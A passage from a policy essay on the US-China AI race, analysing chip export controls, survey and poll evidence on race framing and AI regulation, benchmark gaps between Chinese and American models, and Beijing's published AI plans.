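Nvidia opposed export controls without denying that there was a race. It called the controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world." Sacks agreed that letting Chinese AI run on American chips was better than giving China a reason to build its own. Nvidia had a lot of money at stake. O'Byrne (2026) notes in *But China?* that data centres brought in about 90% of Nvidia's $215.9 billion revenue in the 2026 financial year, although most of that data-centre revenue came from outside China.

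The argument for selling chips to China has some merit. According to Phenomenal World, Biden's controls were at least as likely to have stimulated Chinese innovation as to have contained it, and a Chinese company that builds its software around Nvidia's chips would find it costly to switch. But selling chips now doesn't guarantee that China will stay dependent on them. Chinese policymakers have strong incentives to make their chip supply fully self-reliant, according to Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026). If they will do that anyway, American sales give Chinese developers more computing power in the meantime and may do little to slow the Chinese chip industry.

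The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticizes the winner-takes-all view of AI that it says has taken hold in Washington, including at most think tanks. In the chip disputes, Anthropic and Nvidia both said they wanted America to win but asked the government for opposite policies, which suggests that such a view, however widespread, leaves many policy questions open.

Hawks did better in November 2026. A rule that took effect on the 19th requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in other countries without importing them. Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this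 access entirely, the Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

The rule took effect a week after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in a scandal that involved a suspected Chinese agent. Officials probably needed more than a week to write the rule, so at most the scandal could have weakened Nvidia's opposition at the end. Huang returned to his job eleven days after leaving, and the rule stayed in force.

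### Whose commercial interests?

Oversight also advanced that autumn. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), they agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. Musk's and Zuckerberg's companies signed four months after the dispute over the two men's calls. Signing doesn't prove that they changed their views, because a voluntary accord burdens a company less than a law would and may help it argue that no law is necessary. But the audits go well beyond the voluntary model review that Trump had postponed in May.

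It would be tempting to say that hawkish claims win when they suit commercial interests. The trouble is that companies had interests on both sides of most of these decisions:

| Decision | Companies with reason to welcome it | Companies with reason to oppose it | Who used the race claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, 2022 | AI developers with Chinese competitors | Nvidia and equipment makers | Supporters |
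| SB 1047 vetoed, 2024 | Andreessen Horowitz and many developers | Few | Supporters of the veto |
| H20 and H200 sales, 2025 | Nvidia | Anthropic | Both sides |
| AI order postponed, May 2026 | Developers worried about delays | OpenAI and Anthropic, which backed the order | Supporters of the delay |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | AI developers with Chinese competitors | Nvidia and overseas data centres | Supporters |

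Some company gained from every decision in the table, so the theory would have fitted the opposite outcomes almost as well. Nvidia's defeat in November 2026 counts against a stricter version, that hawks lose whenever a very large company opposes them, because Nvidia was far larger then than in 2022. One could add that the scandal had weakened Nvidia, but the theory explains very little if it needs a new exception for each case that doesn't fit.

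The evidence suggests that a race claim helps most when it gives officials a reason to do what they already favour, as seems to have happened with Trump and regulation. It does much less to settle disputes between powerful companies that both make it. Snyder's theory suggests that such companies may not need to defeat one another, because they can back a package that benefits each of them. The AI Action Plan of 2025 somewhat resembles such a package, with exports for chipmakers, faster permits for data centres, fewer rules for developers and more government contracts for companies that sell to the Pentagon.

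Talk of an AI race hasn't ruled out negotiations with China. Transformer argued in 2026 that the race narrative was undermining international cooperation, but noted reports that the US and Chinese governments were considering official talks on AI. Xi visited Washington that September. As of mid-November, according to Liu and Widder, he and Trump were expected to continue their dialogue on AI at a summit in Shenzhen.

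## What surveys and experiments show about race framing

The few survey experiments on AI race claims have found little sign that such claims make the public want weaker rules, although companies and politicians evidently expect these claims to win people over. In these experiments, researchers show different messages to randomly assigned groups and compare their answers. Researchers have hardly ever tested race claims on the officials who decide policy.

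### Messages about an arms race

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial intelligence*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults. They told everyone that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more, and the other respondents each read one of three short news articles:

- an argument for investing heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, quoting a senior National Security Council official
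- a warning that the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, quoting Elon Musk
- the same warning, quoting Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people

Respondents then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. On average, Americans weakly agreed with both.

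The article about staying ahead of China made little difference to either answer. The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that only the Musk article had a clear effect. That article reduced agreement with more military investment by 27%, which seems to refer to average agreement, not the share of people who changed sides. The Hawking article contained the same warning but did not have the same effect, so the result may depend on the wording or the messenger, or it could be chance. Three articles and two statements make six comparisons, and six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive about 26% of the time.

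The experiment can't show how people react when they first hear that there is a race, because the control group heard it too. It could also have missed small effects. With 500 people in each group and opinion evenly split, sampling error alone could produce a difference of 6 percentage points, and a smaller change can still decide an election.

A Gallup survey found a bigger change on the narrower subject of autonomous AI weapons. Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, report that 39% of Americans supported developing them and 48% were opposed. When Gallup asked them to suppose that other countries developed such weapons first, support rose to 53% and opposition fell to 32%. Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Its partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project,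 which Eric Schmidt founded after his national commission on AI closed.

The 14-point rise comes from comparing two questions, not from a randomised experiment. The second question also asked people to take the rival's weapons as given. In a real debate, voters can doubt claims about a rival, so the effect would probably be smaller. But the result suggests that evidence of what a rival is doing can change opinion more than a general call to stay ahead.

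Cheng (2026) tested threat messages more directly in a preregistered experiment. Messages that presented foreign technology as a national threat made people feel significantly less positive about a foreign AI system. That could help explain support for banning a Chinese chatbot, but someone who dislikes a Chinese chatbot may still want strict rules for American ones. Naming China also doesn't always increase support for a policy. Li (2024) found that presenting American engagement in Africa as a way to counter China did not make the public more supportive of it.

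### Hawkish outlooks and preferred rules

Some people may accept a race claim more readily than others. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China. The survey measured hawkishness with four statements, such as that war is sometimes necessary to protect the country's interests. Respondents also judged six military uses of AI, ranging from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

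On seven-point scales, support for military AI was 0.17 points higher for each extra point of hawkishness, other things being equal. The most hawkish people would therefore be about 1 point more supportive than the most dovish. The difference was larger for belief that AI benefits society, at 0.45 points for each extra point of belief, or 2.7 points across the whole scale. People who saw greater risks in AI were also slightly more supportive. They may have expected rivals to build military AI anyway, but Jungherr and colleagues could not separate this explanation from others.

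Trust in China had no clear association with support for military AI in any of the nine countries. If fear of China were a major reason Americans support military AI, those who distrusted China should have been more supportive. But the analysis also adjusted for hawkishness, which may have hidden some of that effect. And because the survey measured only existing attitudes, it can't show whether race claims make anyone more hawkish.

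In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of proposed AI rules. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to protect people from harm or strengthen innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally.

Respondents chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. This gap understates the preference because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs. When the aims differed, respondents must have chosen safety about 60% of the time. The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. In China, respondents also favored safety proposals, but the difference was not statistically significant.

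Americans also preferred rules from governments to those from technology firms, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. None of the proposals mentioned a rival, so respondents could choose safety without thinking about who might get ahead.

### Legislators, officers and the appearance of strength

In a late 2021 experiment, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, 2023). They randomly varied whether the email told a story, gave expert information or only introduced the think tank. The stories and information emphasised either technological competition or ethics. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about a man whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition (Schiff and Schiff, *In shaping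 AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024).

Compared with the plain introduction, expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. Messages about competition did no better than messages about ethics, regardless of the legislator's party. This is the best evidence available against the idea that mentioning China is especially persuasive to politicians. But the researchers measured clicks on links and interest in a webinar, not votes. State legislators also have little responsibility for national security, so a member of Congress on a defence committee might respond differently.

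The same two researchers and a colleague then surveyed the legislators for *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff). They got 129 responses, a rate of about 2%, so legislators with an interest in AI may be overrepresented. Of those who answered, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait. When they had to choose between two views, 73% chose the view that social and ethical risks were a major concern over the view that the benefits were tremendous and the risks manageable. Republicans were almost as likely as Democrats to choose the first view (70% versus 76%).

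The parties differed more over methods. Formal government regulation appealed to 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans, and Republicans gave much more weight to the views of private companies. Jacobson and colleagues think cooperation later became harder as lobbying grew more coordinated and bills became tougher. Both changes could have happened without legislators becoming more afraid of China.

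Most experiments on military officers have not tested whether a race claim changes the advice they give. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, for example, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 to learn what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions.

Hawkish talk could also influence policy without persuading anyone that the policy is right. In his 2023 book *The Commander-in-Chief Test*, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman argues that voters want a president who seems tough enough to defend the country, so leaders take hawkish positions to look tough, and policy ends up more hawkish than voters want. In survey experiments published in 2019, Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks found that people had more confidence in a leader's attempt to reconcile with a rival when the leader was hawkish. Neither work is about AI, but if the findings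 apply there, a hawkish reputation might help a president negotiate an AI agreement with China as well as avoid one.

An AI investor may not gain the same credibility from sounding tough. *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, from the conservative Institute for Family Studies, reports that voters agreed more with statements by Pope Leo XIV and Senator Josh Hawley than with one by Marc Andreessen. The statements differed in content as well as speaker, so the comparison can't show which mattered.

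### Polls on testing and regulation

Polls in 2026 repeatedly found majorities for AI regulation or safety testing. Some of the pollsters had no obvious stake in the result, including the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*) and Fox News, whose poll Balara (2026) describes in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*. The polling company Verasight published its own results in *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*.

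Groups that campaign for AI safety or regulation commissioned other surveys. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) covered only Republicans, and The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) gives more results from the group's polling. Kahn reports a Future of Life Institute poll, also of Republicans. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* compares eight ways of asking about federal oversight.

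| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,330 adults, February–March | Has the government done too much, too little or about the right amount to regulate AI? | 65% too little; 53% of Republicans |
| Fox News, in Balara | Registered voters, May | How urgent is it for the federal government to address AI regulation? | 77% extremely or very urgent |
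| Verasight | 1,690 adults, June | Should the government have authority to block a risky AI system? | 80% in favour |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 750 Republican voters, May | Do you support a plan Trump is considering for the government to test advanced AI before release? | 77% in favour |
| The same group, in The Hill | Republican voters, May | Should testing be mandatory, voluntary or neither? | 71% mandatory, 17% voluntary, 12% neither |
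| Future of Life Institute, in Kahn | Republican voters, May | Should the government test AI models before release? | 79% in favour |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters | Eight questions about federal oversight | 59% to 78% in favour |

Republican support looks much weaker in the university's poll than in those from campaign groups. The polls asked different questions, and someone could want safety tests but think the overall amount of regulation is about right. But wording probably matters too, and supporters of regulation can also appeal to fear of foreign enemies. Before asking about testing, the pollsters for Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Republicans how worried they were that foreign adversaries, terrorists or criminals could exploit AI. They then presented testing as Trump's idea. In a June poll, the AI Policy Institute (2026) also mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons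 and nuclear attacks when describing government tests.

The wording comparison suggests that this doesn't explain the whole majority. Support varied by 19 points across the eight questions but never fell below 59%. Support was lowest for national-security testing, so mentioning national security does not always raise it.

### When the question names China

Most of these questions don't ask people to give anything up, but a Fox News poll in December 2025 did. According to Balara (2025), eight in ten voters wanted AI developed carefully to manage risks, and two in ten wanted it developed fast to stay ahead of countries like China. In April 2026 Change Research, a polling firm that works largely for Democrats and progressive groups, asked 2,702 registered voters about stricter rules that might give China the lead. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*,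 reports that a majority still wanted the rules, and that more Republicans supported than opposed them.

*Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) reports that worries about jobs and China divide Republicans over the president's approach to AI. The conservative America's New Majority Project concluded from an earlier survey that the threat of Chinese leadership can soften support for restrictions, although only a minority favored rapid development. Mentioning China may therefore reduce support for regulation somewhat without reversing the overall result.

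Surveys suggest that most Americans want their country to lead in AI and also want safety rules. In spring 2025, RAND asked 2,000 Americans how important it was for their country to lead in AI, and 72% gave it at least 6 out of 10 (*Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 2025). That same spring, 80% told Gallup that the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). If both surveys are accurate, at least 52% of Americans held both views, the smallest possible overlap between 72% and 80%.

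Many also believe the United States is behind. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June, 36% said China was more advanced in AI, 12% said the United States was, and a third weren't sure. Convincing voters that China is ahead is evidently not enough to turn most of them against regulation.

However, people may choose differently when a decision affects them than when they answer a poll. Almost three-quarters of RAND's respondents were fairly or very concerned (at least 6 out of 10) about China becoming the world leader in AI. Yet DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app in Apple's US App Store after its release in January 2025.

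### Does persuasion of a small elite explain policy?

If most voters want rules and race arguments still help to block them, those arguments may work by persuading a few powerful people. Trump's decision to postpone the AI order in May 2026 fits that explanation, since last-minute lobbying by a few people probably caused the delay. But that explanation holds only if the race argument changed officials' minds, and Trump may have disliked the order anyway. The experiment on state legislators gives no sign that arguments about competition with China are unusually persuasive.

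Officials may also have started with different preferences from the public. In an exploratory comparison, Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did. Most people in this group have no role in policy, but officials usually come from it, and those who already care more about innovation don't need much persuading to prioritise it.

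Another plausible explanation is that voters give AI regulation low priority. *Views of AI and Data Centers*, from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, reports that 60% of Americans and 59% of Republicans wanted more regulation of AI, but few considered it a top issue. Suppose 70% of voters support a testing law and 30% oppose it, but only 2% of the supporters would change their vote over it, compared with 10% of the opponents. A politician who backs the law would gain votes from 1.4% of the electorate and lose votes from 3%, so it makes sense to oppose the law whatever the politician believes about China.

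Supporters of regulation also disagree about what they want. Fox News found voters divided over who should regulate AI, and in the Annenberg survey only 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead rather than the states. If 70% of voters want regulation but split evenly between three incompatible plans, each plan has about 23% support, and Congress can easily pass nothing.

The elite account also does not easily explain cases in which race arguments lost. Senator Ted Cruz, who has argued that regulation could cost America its lead, tried in 2025 to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. His fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn defeated the proposal, saying that it would leave children and musicians in Tennessee unprotected. On chips, the public seems to be more hawkish than the president. Respondents to a May 2026 survey of 1,000 people by the conservative think tank American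 Compass opposed chip exports to China, but Trump had already allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 there. Public opinion therefore did not decide policy even when it agreed with the hawks, which suggests that public opinion has little influence on AI policy in general more than it suggests that race arguments are especially powerful.

Repetition may still have effects that an experiment with a single message can't detect. Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) quotes Representative Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, who worried that talk of winning the race with China had become "commonplace". Members of Congress have heard such talk for years. If one more message doesn't move them, the claim may never have persuaded them, or it may have done so long ago. To tell which, researchers would have needed to survey the same officials before such talk became common.

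## What measurements and Chinese documents show about the race

In Pew's June 2026 survey, Americans who said China was more advanced in AI outnumbered those who said the United States was by three to one. Tests of the models mostly show the United States ahead. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. American developers have held the top position on it since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

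These figures cover only models that companies have released, and they describe China's position, not Beijing's intent.

### Eight months, two months or none

Epoch's comparison runs to December 2025. Several evaluators have since tested newer Chinese models, and their answers differ widely.

The main official tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body. In November 2025, CAISI (2025) judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model, though still behind the leading American ones. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro the following April and found that it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old. DeepSeek's own results suggested that the model matched American models only two months old.

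In June Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall ability similar to that of an OpenAI model from December, and its hacking ability similar to that of an Anthropic model from February. That puts it six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute found a similar gap in hacking, of four to seven months. It had previously measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models (ones whose parameters anyone can download) released between January and September 2025 (UK AISI, 2026).

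Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

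A week after the release, British and American government testers found a much bigger difference in hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In another test, models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. The best models gained full control of the target in an average of 20 cases, and Kimi K3 never did. These results were preliminary and covered only hacking.

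The House Homeland Security Committee reports that Zhipu had narrowed that gap by September. An American developer found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete hacking tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview from five months earlier. The committee concluded that nobody could still assume Chinese models were safely six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity, though a five-month gap is not much smaller. The more worrying finding is that anyone can download the Zhipu model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

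By late November the forecasts had changed direction again. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that export controls and an American crackdown on copying might cause Chinese models to slip to as much as nine months behind.

| Evaluator | Chinese model, 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4, April | About 2 months behind |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4, April | About 8 months behind |
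| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June | About 6 months behind overall, 4 in hacking |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, June | 4 to 7 months behind in hacking |
| Arena, in Axios | Kimi K3, July | Ahead in front-end coding |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3, July | Well behind in hacking |
| American developer, in the House Homeland Security Committee report | Zhipu's newest model, September | About 5 months behind in building hacking tools |

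DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) said China's lag had shrunk from up to five years to a few months. Epoch's index shows no gap longer than 14 months since 2023, so a five-year gap, if it ever existed, must have narrowed before then.

### Why the measures disagree

CAISI's result deserves more weight than DeepSeek's. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to publish, while CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some that developers could not easily have trained their models on. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces the export controls, but it checked its setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's own scores, and anyone with enough chips can repeat the public tests.

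Easy tests also hide differences between models. CAISI gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and estimates the chance of success as 1/(1 + *e*^(*δ* − *θ*)). Under this formula, a fixed difference in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. CAISI reports ability on a scale where 200 points triple the odds. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time. But if DeepSeek V4 solves an easier task 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 99.6% of the time, so the two look almost equal.

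DeepSeek V4 scored 97% on one mathematics competition, close to GPT-5.5's 100%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

Percentages are even less informative when they compare scores on an arbitrary scale. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the best Chinese and American models were 2.7% apart in Stanford University's AI Index, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, gives about 3%. On Epoch's index, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 6% below Google's Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025 (145.3 against 154.0). On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek V4 scored 37% below GPT-5.5. Yet both differences correspond to a lag of seven or eight months.

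Measuring the gap in months is better, but companies release models at irregular intervals, and a Chinese model rarely matches an American one exactly. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, describes three solutions: compare the Chinese model with the nearest American model above it, compare it with the nearest one below, or fit smooth trend lines to both countries' scores. When DeepSeek's R1 scored 139.3 on Epoch's index in January 2025, the nearest leading American model above it was one month old and the nearest below was four months old, so both figures are correct measurements of the gap.

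The uncertainty in each score makes the gap between Chinese models and the frontier harder to measure. Epoch AI's range for one of Alibaba's leading 2025 models is 6.5 points wide. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so that range covers more than five months of progress. A reported drop in the gap from seven months to five may therefore be only noise.

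Even the conversion from points to months is uncertain. Epoch AI (2026) found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would equal almost seven months. Progress at the frontier may have sped up in 2026, in which case the same lag in months now means a larger difference in ability.

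Kimi K3's results may also differ between website design and hacking because of how Moonshot trained it. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training on the answers of an Anthropic model. American models normally refuse to write hacking tools, so a company that trained on their answers would collect few good examples of hacking. This would explain the difference, but Moonshot may instead have worked harder on website design, so the difference doesn't prove the accusation.

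### Chips and money

The American lead looks far larger in resources than in test scores. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in their sample and China about 15%, though the sample covered only a minority of the world's AI supercomputers. Caixin Global reports Stanford's figure for private American investment in AI as $285.9 billion. An earlier edition of the Stanford report put American private investment in 2024 at nearly 12 times China's, although private figures leave out much of what Chinese governments spend.

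More computing power has not produced a proportionate lead. Epoch estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, and that Moonshot used about 4.2 × 10²⁴ to train Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November. On those figures, Grok 4 took roughly 120 times as much computing power to train as Kimi K2 Thinking and scored about 2 points higher, a lead equal to two months of progress. The Grok estimate is speculative, and Moonshot had four more months to learn from others. Even so, the gap is far larger in computing power than in test scores.

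AI companies need computing power to run experiments and serve customers, as well as to train models. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20% or less. He explained that American companies could spend huge amounts of computing power on research, while Chinese ones used most of theirs to meet existing demand. Lin had reason to make his company look good, so his pessimism is fairly persuasive.

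China may come to depend less on American chips. The delivery company Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, entirely on Chinese processors. Fortune (2026) reports that the model matched OpenAI and Anthropic models from February, and quotes the technology analyst Paul Triolo as saying this would have been "inconceivable in October 2022", when the American controls began. If Meituan's account is right, Chinese chips are good enough to train a strong model, but that doesn't show China can make enough of them for all its developers.

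### What outsiders can test

In 1960, American analysts estimated the number of Soviet missiles from factory capacity, speeches and theories about Soviet aims. Today's analysts can download many of China's best AI models and test them.

An analyst can learn much more from a downloaded model about its quality than about how many copies a country can run. A missile can do only one missile's damage, but a country can run one copy of a model or a million, depending on its chips. If two countries have equally good models and one has five times the computing power, it can put five times as many copies to work on weapons design or hacking. An analyst therefore has to count chips as well, and smuggling and foreign data centres make that hard.

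Public benchmarks also miss models that developers have not released, so they cannot show whether the true gap is larger or smaller than the measured one. If American developers hold their best models back for four months on average and Chinese developers for one, a measured gap of seven months between releases would be a gap of ten months between laboratories (7 + 4 − 1). If a secret Chinese laboratory had a better model than any that China had released, the true gap would be smaller than seven months.

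Military use is even harder to observe. CSET researchers collected more than 2,800 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024, so it is clearly buying AI. The notices don't show how well the products work or what the military buys in secret. Benchmark scores don't show how the military uses AI, since commanders might ignore or misuse an excellent model.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that measurements of AI are imprecise and often wrong, so rivals may reach different conclusions about the balance of power. Both could enter a war expecting to win. Better testing reduces that danger only while analysts have access to the models. The House committee says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If it does, American analysts will have to decide what to infer from missing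 evidence, as they did with Soviet missile bases.

### What Beijing's plans ask for

China's government has set out its aims for AI in several public documents. Under the New Generation AI Development Plan, which the State Council (China's cabinet) issued in July 2017, China was to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. By then the core AI industry was to exceed 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) and related industries 10 trillion. The plan also called for closer cooperation between civilian and military AI.

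The plan plainly aims for China to lead the world, and hawks are right to quote it on that point. But its targets are for industry, research and applications, and none is for AGI. Some of the research it lists, such as brain-inspired computing, could still contribute to AGI.

The State Council's AI+ Initiative of August 2025 is more practical. It set targets for the use of AI agents and new smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and named six areas for AI, including science, manufacturing, consumer goods and public services. The Communist Party's October 2025 recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, call for AI throughout the economy and for China to seize the "commanding heights" of its use in industry. Their list of six industries of the future includes quantum technology, nuclear fusion and robots with AI, but it does not include AGI.

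A few official statements are more ambiguous. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, said that China should attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase is the usual Chinese term for AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of request. ChatGPT had come out five months earlier, so either reading is plausible. In April 2025 Xi told a Politburo study session to use the "whole-nation system", a term for state-led mobilisation that people in China associate with the atomic bomb, but he also told it to focus on applications.

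Published plans show what Beijing wants from local officials, banks and companies, because it has to tell them. But Beijing could run a small secret laboratory without mentioning it in a five-year plan.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment and Kyle Chan of Brookings, who both study Chinese technology policy, think Beijing's main aim is to spread AI through the economy. The Wire China's "China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are" also argues that Beijing puts long-term development first, and calls the story of a race to AGI misleading. In "The Most Dangerous Fiction", Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors."

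*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* looks at behaviour and finds neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Chinese companies regularly publish the parameters of their best models. It would be odd for a government to allow this if it expected those models to give it lasting dominance, though it could allow publication now and stop it later, when the models become more valuable.

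### Companies that aim higher

Some Chinese companies state goals that do not appear in Beijing's plans. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI, and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* counts Alibaba among the established companies that aim at superintelligence, and cites a report that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had made AGI the company's primary objective. In a speech in September 2025, Wu called AGI a certainty and only a first step towards superintelligence. NBC News reported soon afterwards that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence and that some Americans had noticed.

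Chinese executives may say such things to attract investors and researchers, as American executives do. But their companies also build strong models, so it would be a mistake to treat the statements as empty. The Associated Press's *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (2026) described both countries that September as racing to build more powerful models while voicing concern about the risks. That seems to describe the companies fairly too.

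The companies' goals matter because Beijing has great power over them. It could take control of a Chinese company that built AGI even if it had never planned for AGI. This is probably the best reply to the argument from official documents. A government that cares mainly about factories today might care about military dominance once a company offered it the means.

The House committee says federal investigations also found that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to copy American models by collecting their answers. It describes support from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power, and devotes an annex to Zhipu's connection with the military's cyberspace force. Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to companies the government considers a security risk.

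Copying shows that Chinese companies badly want to keep up, and it is a real threat to American companies' profits. It is weaker evidence that they are trying to reach AGI first, because a company can't copy a model that nobody has built yet. The committee's findings about state strategy mostly concern market share. The committee reports that the State Council called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and that researchers at a state academy wrote about making foreign customers dependent on cheap Chinese technology. These findings give a government good reason to worry about Chinese models in power grids or banks, whether or not anyone ever builds AGI.

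Zhipu has shown some caution. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company released the parameters of its next model, GLM-5.3, only after two weeks of safety testing with security companies. Two weeks is short, and OpenAI and Anthropic keep permanent limits on who can use their best hacking models. But a company that thought every day of delay could make it lose the race would probably not have waited.

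Dario Amodei argued in September 2026 that a Chinese lead in AI would be grave. He had given part of his reasoning in a January 2025 essay on DeepSeek, where he wrote that AI systems might soon be able to help build better AI systems, so the leader could turn a temporary lead into a "durable advantage". If a follower stayed seven months behind while the pace of progress tripled, the gap in ability would equal 21 months of progress at the old pace. If progress kept accelerating, a lead of a few months might be enough for the leader to disable a rival's weapons.

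Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that something like this is plausible, but points out that it depends on several assumptions, including that AI can speed up AI research and that the leader can maintain its advantage indefinitely. The first assumption looks increasingly safe, but the second is doubtful as long as Chinese companies can copy American models within months. That copying alarms the House committee, but it also makes a lasting lead harder to keep, which would protect China from an American monopoly and might protect the United States from a Chinese one.

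Amodei's argument is about what would follow if China led, so it can't show that China is likely to lead. The test scores, the chip shortage and Lin's 20% figure are better evidence of how likely that is.

### What American intelligence has published

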